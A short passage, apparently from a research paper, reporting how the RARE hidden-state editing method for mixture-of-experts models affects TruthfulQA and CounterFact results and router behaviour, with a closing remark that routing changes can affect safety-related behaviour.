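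Across six models, RARE raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 41.0% to 58.6%. On CounterFact, which tests whether an edit replaces one factual association with another, the success rate rose from 16.8% to 96.3%. These gains show that the experts respond to information in the router-blind part, but they don't show that routing is unaffected by truthfulness or facts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing the router-visible part of a random vector leaves about 94% of its squared length, so the projection would leave most edits largely intact whatever the router responds to.

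Changes in routing can also affect safety-related behaviour, so developers who edit hidden states need to check both the selected experts and the model's responses.
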